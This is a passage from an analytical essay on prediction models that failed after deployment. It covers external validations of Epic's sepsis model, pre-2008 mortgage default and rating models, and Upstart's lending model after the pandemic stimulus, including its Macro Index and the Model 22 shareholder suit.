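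Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. Three of the studies covered the first version of the sepsis model. Their average AUROC was 0.65, with a margin of error that did not overlap the range Epic reported. Two of the three used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, so the average counts some patients twice. For the study by Kamran and colleagues, the reviewers used the AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, not the 0.47 for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. The average therefore measures how well the model ranks patients, including some whom doctors were already treating.

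The shortfall varied by tool. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts emergency transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward, averaged 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's own. Epic told TechTarget, for the article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. This is correct for the sepsis model, but in August 2025 Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still running the original version.

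Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, switched on the first version of the model in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan study appeared. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments during 2023. The model raised alerts in 7,183 of these visits, and in 550 of those (7.6%) the patient developed sepsis within six hours.

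The reported share of sepsis cases caught within that window was 14.7%, but this excludes 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts fell outside the window. Including them lowers the share to about 10%. A simulated random alert caught 1.3%, so Epic's alert was much better than chance. But among sepsis patients who triggered an alert, the median warning time was 0 minutes. The alerts were also live, so some may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

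### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ damage and a suspected infection. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected when doctors have ordered a culture and antibiotics.

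In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested locally tuned copies of the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The table gives the AUROC at each system, including results from a version of Kamran and colleagues' test that ended at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

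| Health system | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | Also before any sign of clinical suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

At Michigan, where the first version had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47, the second fell by only 0.02. Changes in the definition and in the patients included may explain part of the difference, but the second version also outperformed the first on the same patients at all four systems. Its correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign of clinical suspicion, depending on the system.

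These figures exclude some difficult cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the system. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The alerts were live during the study and could have influenced doctors' orders. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without doctors seeing them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

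Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern United States. They trained the second version of the model on local records and tested it on 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis. Both the number of sepsis cases and the model's accuracy depended heavily on the definition.

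| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Dutta and colleagues also applied Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that performance did not fall significantly under any definition. The Sepsis-3 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Dutta and colleagues dated onset to the first culture or antibiotic. The scores they counted already came before those orders, so the extra restriction could remove very little. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were compared, so leakage may not account for the whole fall.

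The SEP-1 result is more informative because that definition dates sepsis onset by signs of inflammation and organ damage rather than by a doctor's order. Under SEP-1, excluding scores recorded after a culture or antibiotic order lowered the AUROC only slightly. Together with the results from the four health systems, this is good evidence that the second version depends much less on doctors' orders than the first.

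Clinicians' judgement still affects the definition of the outcome. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as free of sepsis if nobody suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. A high AUROC can therefore show that the model predicts doctors' decisions a few hours ahead, but not that it finds patients they would have missed. Even strictly limiting the inputs to data from before the first order cannot correct this, because it doesn't change how the outcome is defined.

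The AUROC also depends on how researchers combine a patient's many scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86.

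They then compared the recent scores at every hour of the stay with whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The first method doesn't count false alerts that a sepsis patient triggers well before the illness begins. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. At Michigan, where patients without sepsis stayed much longer, the same method may have had the opposite effect. The differences between the two methods were smaller at other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues, for instance, obtained an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of a score.

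### Effects on treatment

A model that gives no early warning could still help patients. A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may hesitate to give antibiotics, and an alert at that point could shorten the delay. In a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose clinicians had access to Epic's early warning system received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care.

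Other evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's model did not speed up antibiotic treatment. Dutta and colleagues describe another in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. They note that the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and warn that greater awareness may have added milder cases to the count, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve.

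*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) shows that a model's accuracy and usefulness can diverge. It reports that the model was less accurate in two emergency departments than its vendor had stated, but that children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average after the hospitals introduced it. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study compared patients from before and after the model was introduced, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

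### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

Duke Health in North Carolina developed its own model, Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites. A sepsis model can therefore rank patients well at hospitals that did not develop it, so the poor results of Epic's first version were not inevitable.

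The comparison with Epic's 0.63 at Michigan exaggerates the difference between the models. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, who are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, whereas the Michigan patients were ill enough to be in hospital. The same effect appears in Dutta and colleagues' results for Epic's second version, which had an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

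The result at Summa also cannot rule out label leakage, because doctors at Summa and Duke probably order similar tests when they suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues' test could check for leakage.

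## Mortgage default models before the 2008 crisis

The pneumonia records made asthma patients look safe because they left out the intensive care that kept those patients alive. American mortgage records had a similar gap. A loan officer who doubted an applicant with a poor credit score might ask about the applicant's job, check the answers and refuse the loan. The records included the credit scores of approved borrowers, but not the judgement behind the approvals. If lenders stop making such checks, a model trained on the older records will predict too few defaults. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this happened in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

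### What the models did and who relied on them

A subprime mortgage is, roughly, a home loan to a borrower with recent credit problems, such as missed payments. Lenders increasingly sold these loans through securitisation, in which a bank pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The bank divides the securities it sells into layers. Investors in the top layer get paid first, and those in the bottom layer bear the first losses. A pool of risky loans can therefore support securities rated AAA, the safest grade, if the lower layers can absorb the losses.

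Rating agencies used statistical default models to decide how thick those layers had to be. Standard & Poor's (S&P) called its model LEVELS, and Moody's called its model M3. According to a memo in the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the seller sent a file describing the loans, and the model compared details such as credit scores with data on past mortgages. It then estimated how many loans would fail, how much money the pool would lose, and how large a cushion the safer securities needed.

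Suppose a pool contains 1,000 loans of $200,000 each, and every default loses half the loan. If the model predicts that 10% will default, the expected loss is $10 million, or 5% of the pool. A security that takes losses only after the pool has lost 8% looks safe. If 18% default, the pool loses 9%, and the security takes the loss beyond 8%.

*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), by the head of S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, says that in 1996 the agency replaced a set of scoring rules with a formula based on about 250,000 loans. By 2003, a typical file held at least a thousand loans with 85 or more data points each, so analysts needed a model. S&P did not check whether the data were accurate. The sellers guaranteed them and had to buy back any loan with incorrect details.

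Investors generally accepted ratings "in lieu of conducting a due diligence investigation" of the loans, according to a federal handbook for banks quoted in the Senate memo. Some laws limited how many low-rated bonds pension funds and insurers could hold, and banks typically had to hold more capital against riskier assets. Basel II, a set of international banking guidelines, based capital requirements partly on default probabilities estimated by rating agencies or by banks' own models.

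### How a credit score can change its meaning

Rajan and colleagues distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information is anything a lender can document and a third party can verify, such as a tax return, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value) or the FICO score, which summarizes how someone has handled past debts. Most FICO scores lie between 500 and 800, and they do not reflect income or savings. Soft information is whatever the lender learns but cannot prove to an outsider, such as signs that a borrower may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated a house's value.

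Selling loans changes a lender's incentive to gather soft information. Suppose 100 people with the same middling credit score apply for the same loan. Eighty are reliable and have a 10% chance of default, while the other 20 are unreliable and have a 50% chance. A loan officer can find out which applicants are unreliable for $500 per applicant. On average, the lender loses $30,000 on a loan to an unreliable borrower if it keeps the loan but makes $5,000 if it sells the loan, because buyers see only the credit score and pay the same price for loans to either group.

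If the lender sells a share α of its loans, and does not know in advance which ones, its gain from interviewing everyone and rejecting the unreliable applicants is

20 × [30,000 × (1 − α) − 5,000 × α] − 50,000 = 550,000 − 700,000 × α

A lender that sells 30% of its loans gains $340,000 from the interviews, and one that sells 85% loses $45,000. Interviewing loses money once the lender sells more than about 79%. In the real subprime market, the share of new loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

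While the lender interviews applicants, it makes 80 loans and 8 borrowers default, a rate of 10%. After it stops interviewing them, it makes 100 loans and 18 borrowers default, or 18%. The applicants and their scores are the same, so a model built on the older records still predicts 10%. A held-out test on those records would have confirmed the 10%, as would external validation at any other lender that interviewed its applicants.

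This can happen even when investors are not naive. In Rajan and colleagues' mathematical model, investors know that a lender cannot prove it has screened borrowers, so they assume it has not and pay less for every loan. A careful lender gets the same low price as a careless one, so it still has no reason to interview borrowers. The investors' prices are right on average, but a forecast based on the older loans is wrong.

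The theory also predicts that the errors should appear mainly at low scores. Even a lender that keeps its loans will not interview applicants with excellent scores, because too few of them are unreliable to justify the cost. After lenders start selling their loans, the default rate should therefore rise for low scores but stay about the same for high scores.

This is an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 about models for judging government policy. A statistical relation reflects how people behaved under the incentives of the time. When the incentives change, people behave differently and the relation can fail, however well it fitted the old data. Unlike the scanner stamp, a credit score reflects real risk, because people who have missed payments are more likely to default. But the default rate at each score was unstable because it depended on screening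 that nobody had recorded.

### Tests on subprime loans

The researchers tested the theory on about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006, all for first-time home purchases. If lenders were using soft information, borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio should have paid a range of interest rates. These two numbers explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006.

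More accurate credit scores or more uniform contracts could also have produced this trend. But the variation in rates among borrowers with the same score shrank by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores. A loss of soft information should affect low scores more, but uniform contracts would not obviously do so. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This also fits the theory, because an interest rate that reflects a loan officer's judgement contains information that the credit score lacks.

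Next, the researchers built a default model from loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average. Its inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented their income. They used it to predict defaults within two years for each later vintage (all loans issued in the same period).

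| Year of issue | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model predicted too few defaults every year, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans. It grew fastest for borrowers with low scores. A credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 0.9 points larger in the 2001 vintage and about 8 points larger in the 2006 vintage.

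The use of each loan's interest rate as an input probably exaggerates the errors. The model included it because lenders charge risky borrowers more, but interest rates in general fell after 2000, when the Federal Reserve cut them sharply. The model would have treated the lower rates as a sign of safer borrowers. For fully documented loans, a fall of two percentage points in the interest rate reduces the model's predicted odds of default by about 37%, even if the borrowers are no safer.

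A comparison between two kinds of loan is less exposed to this problem. Borrowers with full documentation had proved their income and assets, so lenders had less to gain from soft information about them. Borrowers with low documentation had not proved their income, and some had documented nothing. Rajan and colleagues fitted a separate model to each kind of loan and, for each vintage, refitted it on all earlier vintages. They also applied this method to loans from 1999 and 2000 as a placebo test. Lenders' incentives had changed little by then, so the errors should have been close to zero.

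| Year of issue | Error, low documentation (points) | Error, full documentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.9 | about 0 |
| 2000 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2001 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

In the placebo years, the errors for low-documentation loans were not statistically distinguishable from zero. From 2003, they were clearly larger than the errors for full-documentation loans, as the theory predicts. The results for 2001 and 2002 fit the theory less well, because both kinds of loan had errors of about 3 to 4 points. This suggests that something other than the loss of soft information, perhaps the 2001 recession, caused much of the early shortfall.

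All the loans in the study, even the early ones, were securitised, so the researchers could not compare them with loans that lenders had kept. They also measured securitisation for the whole market rather than for each lender, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes over the same decade. Their model only resembled LEVELS in approach, so its errors are a better guide to the direction of the agencies' mistakes than to their size.

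### Falling house prices

The main rival explanation is that house prices fell. When prices rise, a borrower who cannot keep up the payments can refinance or sell the house to repay the loan. When prices fall, the house may be worth less than the debt, and then neither option works.

Rajan and colleagues tested whether house prices explained the errors by adding to the model the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan was issued. Forecasters could not have known this change at the time, so the test favors the house-price explanation. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points on the 2005 vintage and from 15.1 to 6.1 points on the 2006 vintage, so about half of it remained. For loans issued from 2001 to 2004, adding house prices made little difference, as expected, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

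House prices could still explain part of the remaining half. The model learned how prices affect defaults from years when prices were rising almost everywhere, so it had to extrapolate to a fall. A homeowner whose house has gained 5% can sell and repay the loan almost as easily as one whose house has gained 15%, but a homeowner who owes more than the house is worth cannot repay the loan from the sale. If defaults jump at that point, the model will have underestimated the effect of the fall. State averages also understate the falls in some cities.

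The loss of screening and the fall in prices probably made each other worse. In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) found that, after adjusting loan performance for differences in borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions, the quality of new subprime loans deteriorated for six years in a row before the crisis. They also found that rapidly rising house prices masked the problem between 2003 and 2005. Unreliable borrowers caused smaller losses while they could refinance.

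The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) goes further and argues, too strongly, that falling prices only revealed the bad loans and did not cause the defaults. Some borrowers who defaulted in 2007 would have refinanced if prices had kept rising, so the fall was one cause of those defaults even if poor lending was another. The claim also conflicts with Rajan and colleagues' estimate that house prices account for about half of the error on the last two vintages.

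### Other explanations for the worse loans

Securitisation also lowers a lender's cost of funds, which makes it profitable to lend to riskier people even if the lender screens them as carefully as before. But interest rates among people with the same credit score converged. If lenders had kept screening as carefully, they would have charged the riskier borrowers more, and those rates would have spread out.

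*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) provides more direct support. It compares groups of loans with similar recorded risk but different chances of being sold, and the group that was easier to sell had more defaults. The comparison relies on a market rule of thumb that treated a FICO score of 620 as a dividing line. It is convincing only if 620 mattered because of resale. If lenders had their own reasons to check applicants less carefully above that score, defaults would have been higher there even without securitisation.

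Fraud is harder to separate from the loss of soft information. According to the Senate memo, reports of suspected mortgage fraud rose from about 5,600 in 2002 to about 35,000 in 2006. A false income statement or an inflated appraisal corrupts the hard information. Rajan and colleagues count such deception as part of their mechanism because, they argue, a careful lender could have uncovered it, which makes their idea of soft information very broad. The prediction errors can show that loans had become worse in ways the records missed, but not whether lenders had stopped interviewing applicants or started accepting false documents.

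### What the agencies could have seen

The loans issued in 2001 had complete two-year records by the end of 2003. Anyone with loan-level data could then have compared their defaults with the predictions of a model built on older loans and found an error of about 4 percentage points. A year later, the same comparison would have found a similar error for the 2002 vintage. By the end of 2006, four vintages in a row would have had more defaults than the model predicted, the latest by almost 8 percentage points. House prices had been rising for most of that time.

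Common measures would have suggested that loans were getting safer. The actual default rate fell from 16.0% for loans made in 2001 to 11.9% for loans made in 2003, and borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. Default data showed a problem only in comparison with the model's predictions, which fell much further. The link between interest rates and credit scores offered an earlier clue, because measuring it doesn't require waiting two years for defaults. That clue would have been ambiguous, but it could have prompted someone to ask whether lenders were still checking applicants.

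Raiter says that his group at S&P collected data on about 2.8 million loans and finished a preliminary analysis by early 2004. The analysis suggested that the existing model underestimated the risk of some subprime loans and some Alt-A loans, a category between subprime and ordinary mortgages. S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005 and, as far as he knows, never adopted a version based on the larger dataset. His requests for funding had failed in three successive budgets. In an internal email from March 2005, listed in the Senate exhibits, the writer complained that a new version could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

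Raiter believes that adopting the new model by early 2005 would have made the worst loans unprofitable. Rajan and colleagues' results suggest a smaller benefit. Refitting their model on all earlier vintages cut the error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. Even these reductions are optimistic, because the refitted model for 2005 was fitted to the two-year outcomes of 2004 loans, which nobody could have known until the end of 2006. Rajan and colleagues also warn that a longer history can make a model worse by mixing loans from before and after a change in lenders' behaviour. According to S&P Global, a later version of LEVELS draws on nearly eight million loans issued since 1998, a period that includes both kinds of lending.

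The agencies made some corrections before the crisis. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive argues that the company responded to the growing risk by steadily raising its loss expectations for subprime pools between 2003 and 2006 and requiring larger cushions against losses. But the extra protection may not have gone to the pools that needed it most. In pools from 2005 and 2006 where at least 30% of the loans had low documentation, Rajan and colleagues found little relation between the size of the cushion beneath the AAA securities and the error of their default model.

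In July 2006, S&P updated LEVELS and concluded that subprime securities needed 40% more loss protection, but it did not retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's had a similar policy. Raiter says senior managers at S&P feared that re-rating old securities would make ratings volatile and might cost the company revenue. Investors therefore continued to rely on ratings from the version of LEVELS that S&P had replaced.

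In July 2007, S&P downgraded 612 subprime securities and Moody's downgraded 399. S&P still forecast a mild decline in property values, averaging 8% between 2006 and 2008, with the lowest point in early 2008 (statement reproduced on the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2007). In November 2007, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60% and reduced its model's reliance on credit scores. By then, almost four years had passed since the 2001 vintage completed its two-year record, and lenders had already issued the loans of 2005 and 2006. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded more than 6,300 subprime securities. Pension funds and insurers had to sell securities that no longer met their rating requirements, which added to the market turmoil.

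## Upstart's lending model after the pandemic stimulus

The mortgage models failed mainly because lenders had stopped checking borrowers as carefully. A model that predicts defaults can also fail when a lender's methods stay the same but the economy changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US government support helped people repay their loans, and defaults rose when it ended. Upstart, an online lender that promotes its machine-learning model as an improvement on credit scores, built a strong record while the support lasted and struggled afterward.

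### The model and the lenders that relied on it

Upstart runs a marketplace for loans, mostly unsecured personal loans. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Upstart (2025) reported that it connected borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, and that its software handled about 91% of loans without human involvement. It earns most of its revenue from fees.

Other institutions therefore bear much of the risk. As its chief executive, Girouard (2022), explained in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, banks and credit unions usually keep the loans to safer borrowers, while institutional investors buy most of the riskier ones. Some loans end up in securitisations. In April 2026, the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated the 50th securitisation of Upstart loans, a pool worth about $320 million. Upstart also plans to open a national bank that would become the main originator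 of its loans, according to Pape (2026) in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*

Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, studied Upstart's lending model using data from the company, where Carmichael worked. They found that education and employment history accounted for much of the model's advantage over standard credit data. A traditional model would have rejected 60% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 who received a loan through Upstart. Among all personal loans funded through Upstart, credit scores below 700 had no relation to default.

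That last result makes credit scores look less useful than they are. Upstart approves a person with a low score only if other details are reassuring, so its low-scoring borrowers are more reliable than most people with low scores. The same problem affects Girouard's claim that the model separates good borrowers from bad ones with five times the precision of the FICO score, because the comparison covers only approved loans. The model probably ranks borrowers better than a credit score does, but these figures overstate the difference.

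### Stimulus, forbearance and the loans of 2021

In response to the pandemic, Congress extended unemployment benefits and sent payments to households. *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2023) cites a survey in which the share of adults who would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent rose from 64% in early April 2020 to 70% in July. The delinquency rate on consumer loans at commercial banks fell from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later.

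Support also affected credit records. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, a lender that let an up-to-date borrower pause payments generally had to keep reporting the account as current. The government suspended payments on most federal student loans until 2023. A credit score could therefore stay high even if the borrower could not have kept up normal payments.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same credit score. In normal times, 100 of them would have missed payments and dropped to a lower score, and 5% of the other 900 would default on a new loan. If a payment pause keeps the 100 at the higher score, and 20% of them later default, the default rate at that score rises from 5% to 6.5%. Nobody's finances have changed, but the meaning of the score has, as it did when mortgage lenders stopped screening. Girouard's account of the period does not separate this effect from that of the stimulus payments,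 so it is unclear how much this effect mattered for Upstart.

Lending grew while defaults were low. According to Jagtiani and colleagues, the American personal loan market shrank from $157 billion to $145 billion in 2020, then grew to $167 billion in 2021 and $222 billion in 2022. Investors who had earned more than they expected had good reason to buy more loans, but stronger borrower demand would also have expanded the market.

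The first public signs of trouble came within months of the stimulus ending. S&P Global (2022) reported in March that David Chiaverini, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, had downgraded Upstart's shares because securitisations of its 2021 loans were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020. Chiaverini also noted that the company had never operated through a true recession. By August, some banks and investors had reduced or paused their funding, and Upstart expected its revenue to fall by 25% in a single quarter.

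Girouard wrote that month that the stimulus had sharply reduced defaults in 2020 and that its end had raised them again in late 2021. For loans made from 2018 to 2021, he expected every quarterly vintage that banks had kept to meet its target return. Among vintages sold to investors, he expected 12 to beat their targets and five to miss them (these add up to 17, but the period has only 16 quarters). An investor who had put the same amount into every vintage could expect to earn 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%.

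These returns were partly forecasts, and weighting the vintages equally overstates the overall return if the later vintages were larger. Suppose an early vintage returns 12% and a later one 4%. An investor who put $1 million into each earns 8%, but one who put $1 million into the first and, impressed by its return, $5 million into the second earns 5.3%.

### Ranking borrowers and predicting defaults

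Girouard defended the model mainly by pointing to its ability to tell safer borrowers from riskier ones. Investors also needed it to predict how many borrowers would default, because that determines the interest rate a loan must carry. The invented example below has three equal groups of borrowers with one-year loans. The lender sets interest rates to earn 8% if the predictions are right, and loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults.

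| Group | Predicted defaults | Defaults with stimulus | Defaults afterwards | Return with stimulus | Return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Medium risk | 8% | 4% | 12% | 13% | 3% |
| High risk | 16% | 8% | 24% | 18% | −2% |

The model ranks the groups correctly in both periods, and its AUROC rises slightly, from 0.65 with stimulus to 0.67 afterwards, while defaults triple. Its calibration is poor in both periods. With stimulus, it predicts too many defaults, and investors are unlikely to complain about that error because it makes them money. But a vintage that defaults at half the predicted rate is still a warning that the model cannot predict the level of defaults.

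The riskiest loans have the best returns with stimulus and the worst afterwards, because multiplying every default rate by the same number adds the most defaults to the loans that already had the highest rates. This may be why some of the vintages sold to investors, who bought the riskier loans, missed their targets, while none of those the banks kept did.

Jagtiani and colleagues provide independent evidence that a lender's ranking can survive such a shock. They studied LendingClub, another online lender, which graded each loan partly on data that credit scores leave out. For loans made between 2014 and 2019, the grades continued to predict default better than FICO scores did during 2020 and 2021. The study, by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and a retired colleague from Chicago, tested the model under conditions that were new to it. But government support lasted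 for much of those two years, and none of the loans came from the 2021 boom. The study therefore supports the claim about ranking, for a different company, but cannot show whether anyone predicted the level of defaults after support ended.

### An index of the economy's effect

Upstart now publishes the Upstart Macro Index, an estimate of how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans. The index is a multiple of the long-run average default rate, adjusted for changes in who is borrowing (Upstart, 2026). On September 3, 2026, it stood at 1.50, so a group of borrowers with a normal default rate of 8% would be expected to default at a rate of 12%.

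To calculate the index, Upstart adds the calendar date to a model that includes thousands of details about borrowers and loans. The model predicts whether each borrower will be up to date, behind or in default in each month of the loan. This lets Upstart use recent missed payments without waiting months for defaults. Upstart then changes the date but keeps the borrowers the same, and treats the difference in predicted risk as the effect of the economy.

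The index also affects the approval and pricing of new loans. If it rises after a lender has issued a loan, the borrower is more likely to default than the interest rate allowed for. Upstart states that it cannot accurately forecast economic conditions, so the index reflects current conditions but does not protect lenders against later changes.

A company can use its own index to excuse its own errors. The date captures any change over time that the model's other inputs miss. If a new advertising campaign attracts less reliable borrowers, or a payment pause inflates credit scores, the model may attribute the extra defaults to the date, and Upstart will report them as an effect of the economy. For example, if a weak economy multiplies defaults by 1.2 and a decline in borrower quality multiplies them by 1.25, the index will be 1.50, the same as if the economy had caused the whole increase.

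Upstart answers that its many inputs control for changes in borrowers, and that the index is highly correlated with the savings rate, inflation and interest rates. The correlation is some support, but all of these moved a great deal when the pandemic ended, so the index could also correlate with anything else that changed at the same time. The economic data are also mixed. Upstart (2026) reported that the savings rate fell to 2.6% in April 2026, its lowest in nearly four years, which would leave borrowers with less money to draw on if their income fell. But unemployment was only 4.3%, and the index was 1.46.

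The company also revises past readings, and in the same update it lowered its figure for March from 1.42 to 1.37. In February, Upstart (2026) changed how it dated some losses and recalculated the index for every vintage. Revisions are normal for economic statistics and Upstart discloses them, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the loan data. They could compare Upstart's defaults with those on similar loans from other lenders. If defaults elsewhere had risen by 20% when the index was at 1.50, the economy would be a poor explanation for the rest of the increase.

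The distinction affects how investors judge the company. In November 2026, Upstart cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion. Paul Gu, who had succeeded Girouard as chief executive in May, blamed economic pressure for the weaker outlook and credited the company's technology and marketing for its record profit on fees, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). The economic pressure was real. Inflation had risen to 3.7%, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*. But a company that measures the economy with its own model can always blame the economy for bad results and credit itself for good ones.

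### Model 22 and the missed forecast of 2025

After the losses on its 2021 loans, Upstart tried to make its model respond faster to economic changes, but in 2025 the model responded too strongly. Upstart launched a new version, Model 22, in early May of that year. Its conversion rate, the share of loan inquiries that end in a loan, rose from about 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second, and in August the company raised its revenue forecast for the year from $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion. Gu told investors that the new model had increased the company's advantage in "separation accuracy", which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not how well it predicts the overall default rate.

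The index rose modestly in July and August. In response, the model approved fewer people and offered higher interest rates, and the conversion rate fell to 20.6%. About 2.08 million inquiries led to 428,000 loans in the third quarter, 69,000 fewer than at the earlier rate. Lending was still 80% higher than a year before, but on November 4 Upstart lowered its annual forecast to $1.035 billion. Its shares closed 9.7% lower the next day.

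Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but that this was better than underreacting. In American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), Jefferies analyst John Hecht called the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market.

Gu said that part of the explanation was statistical, because Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy and the measured default risk can therefore move by chance. Suppose an estimate depends on 10,000 borrowers, of whom 200 would normally fall behind in a month. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 14, or 7%, which is enough to raise an index from 1.40 to 1.50. Upstart said it had since cut this measurement error by about half. Averaging over more months reduces such errors, but the lender then responds more slowly when the economy actually worsens.

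On April 7, 2026, a shareholder sued Upstart and four of its executives. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) names the plaintiff as Anthony Dunn. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals and that the executives knew this or recklessly ignored it. It also alleges that they misled investors by praising the model's accuracy and raising the forecast, and that three of them sold about $15 million in shares during the period.

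These are allegations, and parts of them go beyond what the executives said. In remarks quoted in the complaint, Girouard and Gu referred to "our model" when discussing the overreaction, and Gu said the company had built the model's fast response over several years, so the fault could be older than Model 22. Upstart's November admission also does not prove that anyone knew of the problem in August. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about securities litigation, found the case surprising because lenders more often get into trouble by approving too many people.

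When Particle News summarised the suit in *Shareholder Lawsuit Accuses Upstart of Misleading AI Claims and Seeks Lead Plaintiffs*, no court had certified a class or ruled on the merits, and investors had until June 8, 2026 to apply to lead it.

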